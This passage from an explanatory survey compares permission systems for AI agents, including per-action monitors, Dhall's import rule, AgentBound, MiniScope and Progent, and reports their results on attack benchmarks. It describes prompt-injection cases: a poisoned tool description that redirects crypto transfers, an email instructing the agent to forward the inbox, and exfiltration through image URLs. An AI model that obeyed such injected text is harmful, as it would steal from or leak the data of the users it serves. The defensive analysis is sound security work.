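A monitor that judges each action in its current context can let an agent list files and still block a deletion when the agent requests it. The survey argues that a harmless command, such as listing files, may prepare for a later deletion, and that foreseeing this would require simulating everything the agent will do. But the monitor can block the deletion without foreseeing it. Schneider's two-state monitor similarly prevents leaks by keeping a record of the past, without predicting what comes next.

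A more charitable reading is that "risk" includes probability. Developers can't tell from the limit how often the assistant will lose money, and the halting problem does rule out a general method for calculating this from an agent's instructions. Even so, the average daily loss can't exceed €10,000, because no single day's loss can. Developers can also test a particular agent to estimate how often it fails, although an attacker may find situations the tests didn't cover.

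The survey's own proposal divides a score for trust in the agent's current beliefs and plans by a score for how destructive an action could be, and allows the action only if the result is high enough. This requires someone to estimate the potential damage before the action happens. For one call to `limited_pay`, €500 would be a natural estimate.

The survey makes a stronger point about permissions such as reading email, which an agent can use to summarise a meeting or to find links for resetting passwords. A limit of 20 emails a day would not prevent serious harm if one of them contained such a link. Numerical limits work best when damage builds up in small amounts, as it does with payments or deleted records.

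Software cannot calculate the worst case for every set of commands. Harrison and colleagues proved this for permission systems whose commands can change the permissions. The calculation for `limited_pay` is easy because the designers wrote the limits into the command and gave the agent no way to change them.

### Dhall's imports

Even a total language may need access to the outside world. A Dhall program, for example, can import other Dhall code from a local file or a web address. According to Dhall's library documentation, it can also import an environment variable by writing `env:` followed by the name. Environment variables are settings that an operating system passes to programs, and they often contain passwords and other secrets. One import can therefore read a secret and another can contact a server, which are the two parts of the dangerous combination.

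Suppose a company's configuration file imports code from a website, and an attacker takes over that site. The new code could try to read a password from an environment variable and include it in a header, the extra information that accompanies a web request. The configuration language Dhall blocks this with a rule called the *referential sanity check*, which allows only local code to import local files or environment variables. In one of Dhall's test files, a program imports remote code that tries to import an environment variable, and Dhall must reject it. A comment in the file gives this kind of theft as one reason for the rule. The rule also ensures that remote code has the same meaning for everyone who imports it.

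The restriction depends on where the code comes from and doesn't limit what it can compute. Remote code can use Dhall's functions, lists and arithmetic, but it can't read the user's secrets. Dhall also rejects circular imports, such as two files `foo` and `bar` that import each other. Without that rule, Dhall could follow the imports forever, even though every function in both files terminates.

Dhall's designers promise on its front page that programs will never leak secrets, and say they treat it as a bug in the language's specification if malicious code can't be run safely. The referential sanity check supports that promise for code from the web. But if an AI agent writes a program and a developer saves it as a local file, the program has the permissions of local code, so the check would not stop it from reading an environment variable and putting the value in a request header. A developer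 who runs such programs should remove secrets from the environment or block network access.

### Working out what a task needs

To apply least privilege, somebody has to determine which access a task requires. AgentBound does this for *MCP servers*, programs that give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers often run with all the user's access. AgentBound gives each one a list of permitted capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and runs it in a container that blocks everything else. The user approves the specific folders and web addresses that the server can access.

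Language models write the first draft of each server's list of capabilities from its source code. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers. Most did not reply, but 17 accepted the draft and four rejected it, which gives the reported accuracy of about 81%. The researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers. The models' lists matched these on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, although only 28 of the 48 lists matched exactly. Most of the differences were missing capabilities, which could stop a server from working, and six were unnecessary capabilities.

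*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the required access instead. It covers online accounts that use OAuth, a standard for giving an application part of a user's access without sharing the password. OAuth divides access into *scopes*, each of which permits a group of operations. MiniScope gives each scope a weight, which by default is the number of operations it permits. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan.

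Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately may permit more operations than necessary. Suppose a plan needs operations A and B. One scope permits A and two other operations, another permits B and three others, and a third permits both A and B and three others. The first two scopes permit 3 and 4 operations, so their counts add up to 7, while the third permits only 5. Designers often face this kind of choice with Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations are each covered by more than one scope.

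Zhu and colleagues compared these calculations with language models' choices. The better commercial models found the optimal set in 70–83% of cases, and open-source models did so in 20–34%. The researchers also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could modify and delete emails, although its interface advertised only reading.

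However, MiniScope's default cost function counts operations regardless of what they do. A scope with one operation that deletes a mailbox would count as smaller than a scope with two that read message labels. Developers can supply a different cost function, but then they have to judge the danger themselves. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. Two sets might have the same cost even though one exposes a user's contacts and the other a user's files.

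### Rules for individual calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both the tools an agent can call and the arguments it can pass to them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first set of rules, which allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the agent needs more tools. The rule-writing model proposes new rules, and an SMT solver, the kind of program Cedar's analysis uses, detects that they permit more calls than the old ones. Progent then prompts for approval.

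Next, the agent finds the user's name on Slack, and the policy-writing model limits messages to that recipient. The solver confirms that this change only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy-writing model follows that instruction and tries to allow the email, the change would expand the agent's permissions and again need approval.

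Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark described earlier, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi, He and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* reran Progent with handwritten rules and found that Progent's results were within two percentage points of those of the paper's own system.

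The main tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so they measured how well the model wrote rules, not the protection that approval adds. With the first set of rules fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every expansion, none did. The agents ran on GPT-4o. Newer models resist many of these attacks without help, so the reduction in successful attacks would probably be smaller today.

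### What the limits still allow, and what they cost

All three systems still permit some harmful calls. In one AgentBound test, a tool that tells the time had a poisoned description containing instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. AgentBound could not prevent this, because the transfers still went through a permitted service. Similarly, once a MiniScope user allows an agent to send email, the agent can choose any recipient. Progent can restrict recipients, but on ASB it sometimes allowed malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

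AgentBound and MiniScope added little computing time. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to an average operation and a few tenths of a second to server startup, while MiniScope increased total running time by 1–6%. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should also measure how often a defence blocks legitimate actions and how much work it creates for users. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents completed under AgentBound.

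Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that people would have to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Language models wrote the requests and the researchers simulated the users, so real rates may differ. With Progent on AgentDojo, 6% of rule changes needed approval, which isn't directly comparable to a share of user requests. In both systems, a person who approves everything loses much of the protection.

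### Text that becomes an action later

Progent does not cover attacks that change only an agent's text output, and AgentBound excludes attacks that affect only what the model writes. Such text can do harm when another program or a person acts on it. For example, a Dhall program might return this setting:

```
{ keepBackupsForDays = 0 }
```

The program finishes immediately and deletes nothing. If a backup system then reads the setting and removes every copy older than zero days, the company loses its backups. Dhall's guarantees cover the program's evaluation but not the system that uses its result.

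The earlier measure of hazard can include the receiver:

```
H(L, R, s) = max over p in L of h(R(value(p), s))
```

A program p returns `value(p)`, and R turns that value and the current state s into a new state. If R only displays a number, the hazard may be close to zero. If R is a shell, a language that can only return text is as hazardous as the shell, because one of its programs returns the worst command the shell could run. "Free of effects" describes only what a program does while it runs, so a designer also has to know where the result goes.

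Even displaying a program's answer can leak data. Suppose a chat window automatically loads any image whose web address appears in an answer. A program with no network access could return an address that points to an attacker's server and contains a password, and the chat window would send the password to that server when it requested the image.

Designers can reduce the danger by restricting the type of the result. ELBA's calculator can return only a whole number, which can't contain a shell command. But if a payment program uses that number as an amount in euros, a result of 5,000,000 is dangerous. The payment program needs its own limits, such as those in `limited_pay`, whether the number comes from a person, a total language or unrestricted Python.

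People need similar protection when they act on an agent's advice. If the invoice assistant reports that Ash Ltd has changed its bank account, an accountant may transfer €200,000 to the new account by hand, far more than the assistant could pay in a day. The accountant can first call Ash Ltd on a number already in their own company's records, because a number in the assistant's message may have come from the same fraudulent invoice as the new bank details.
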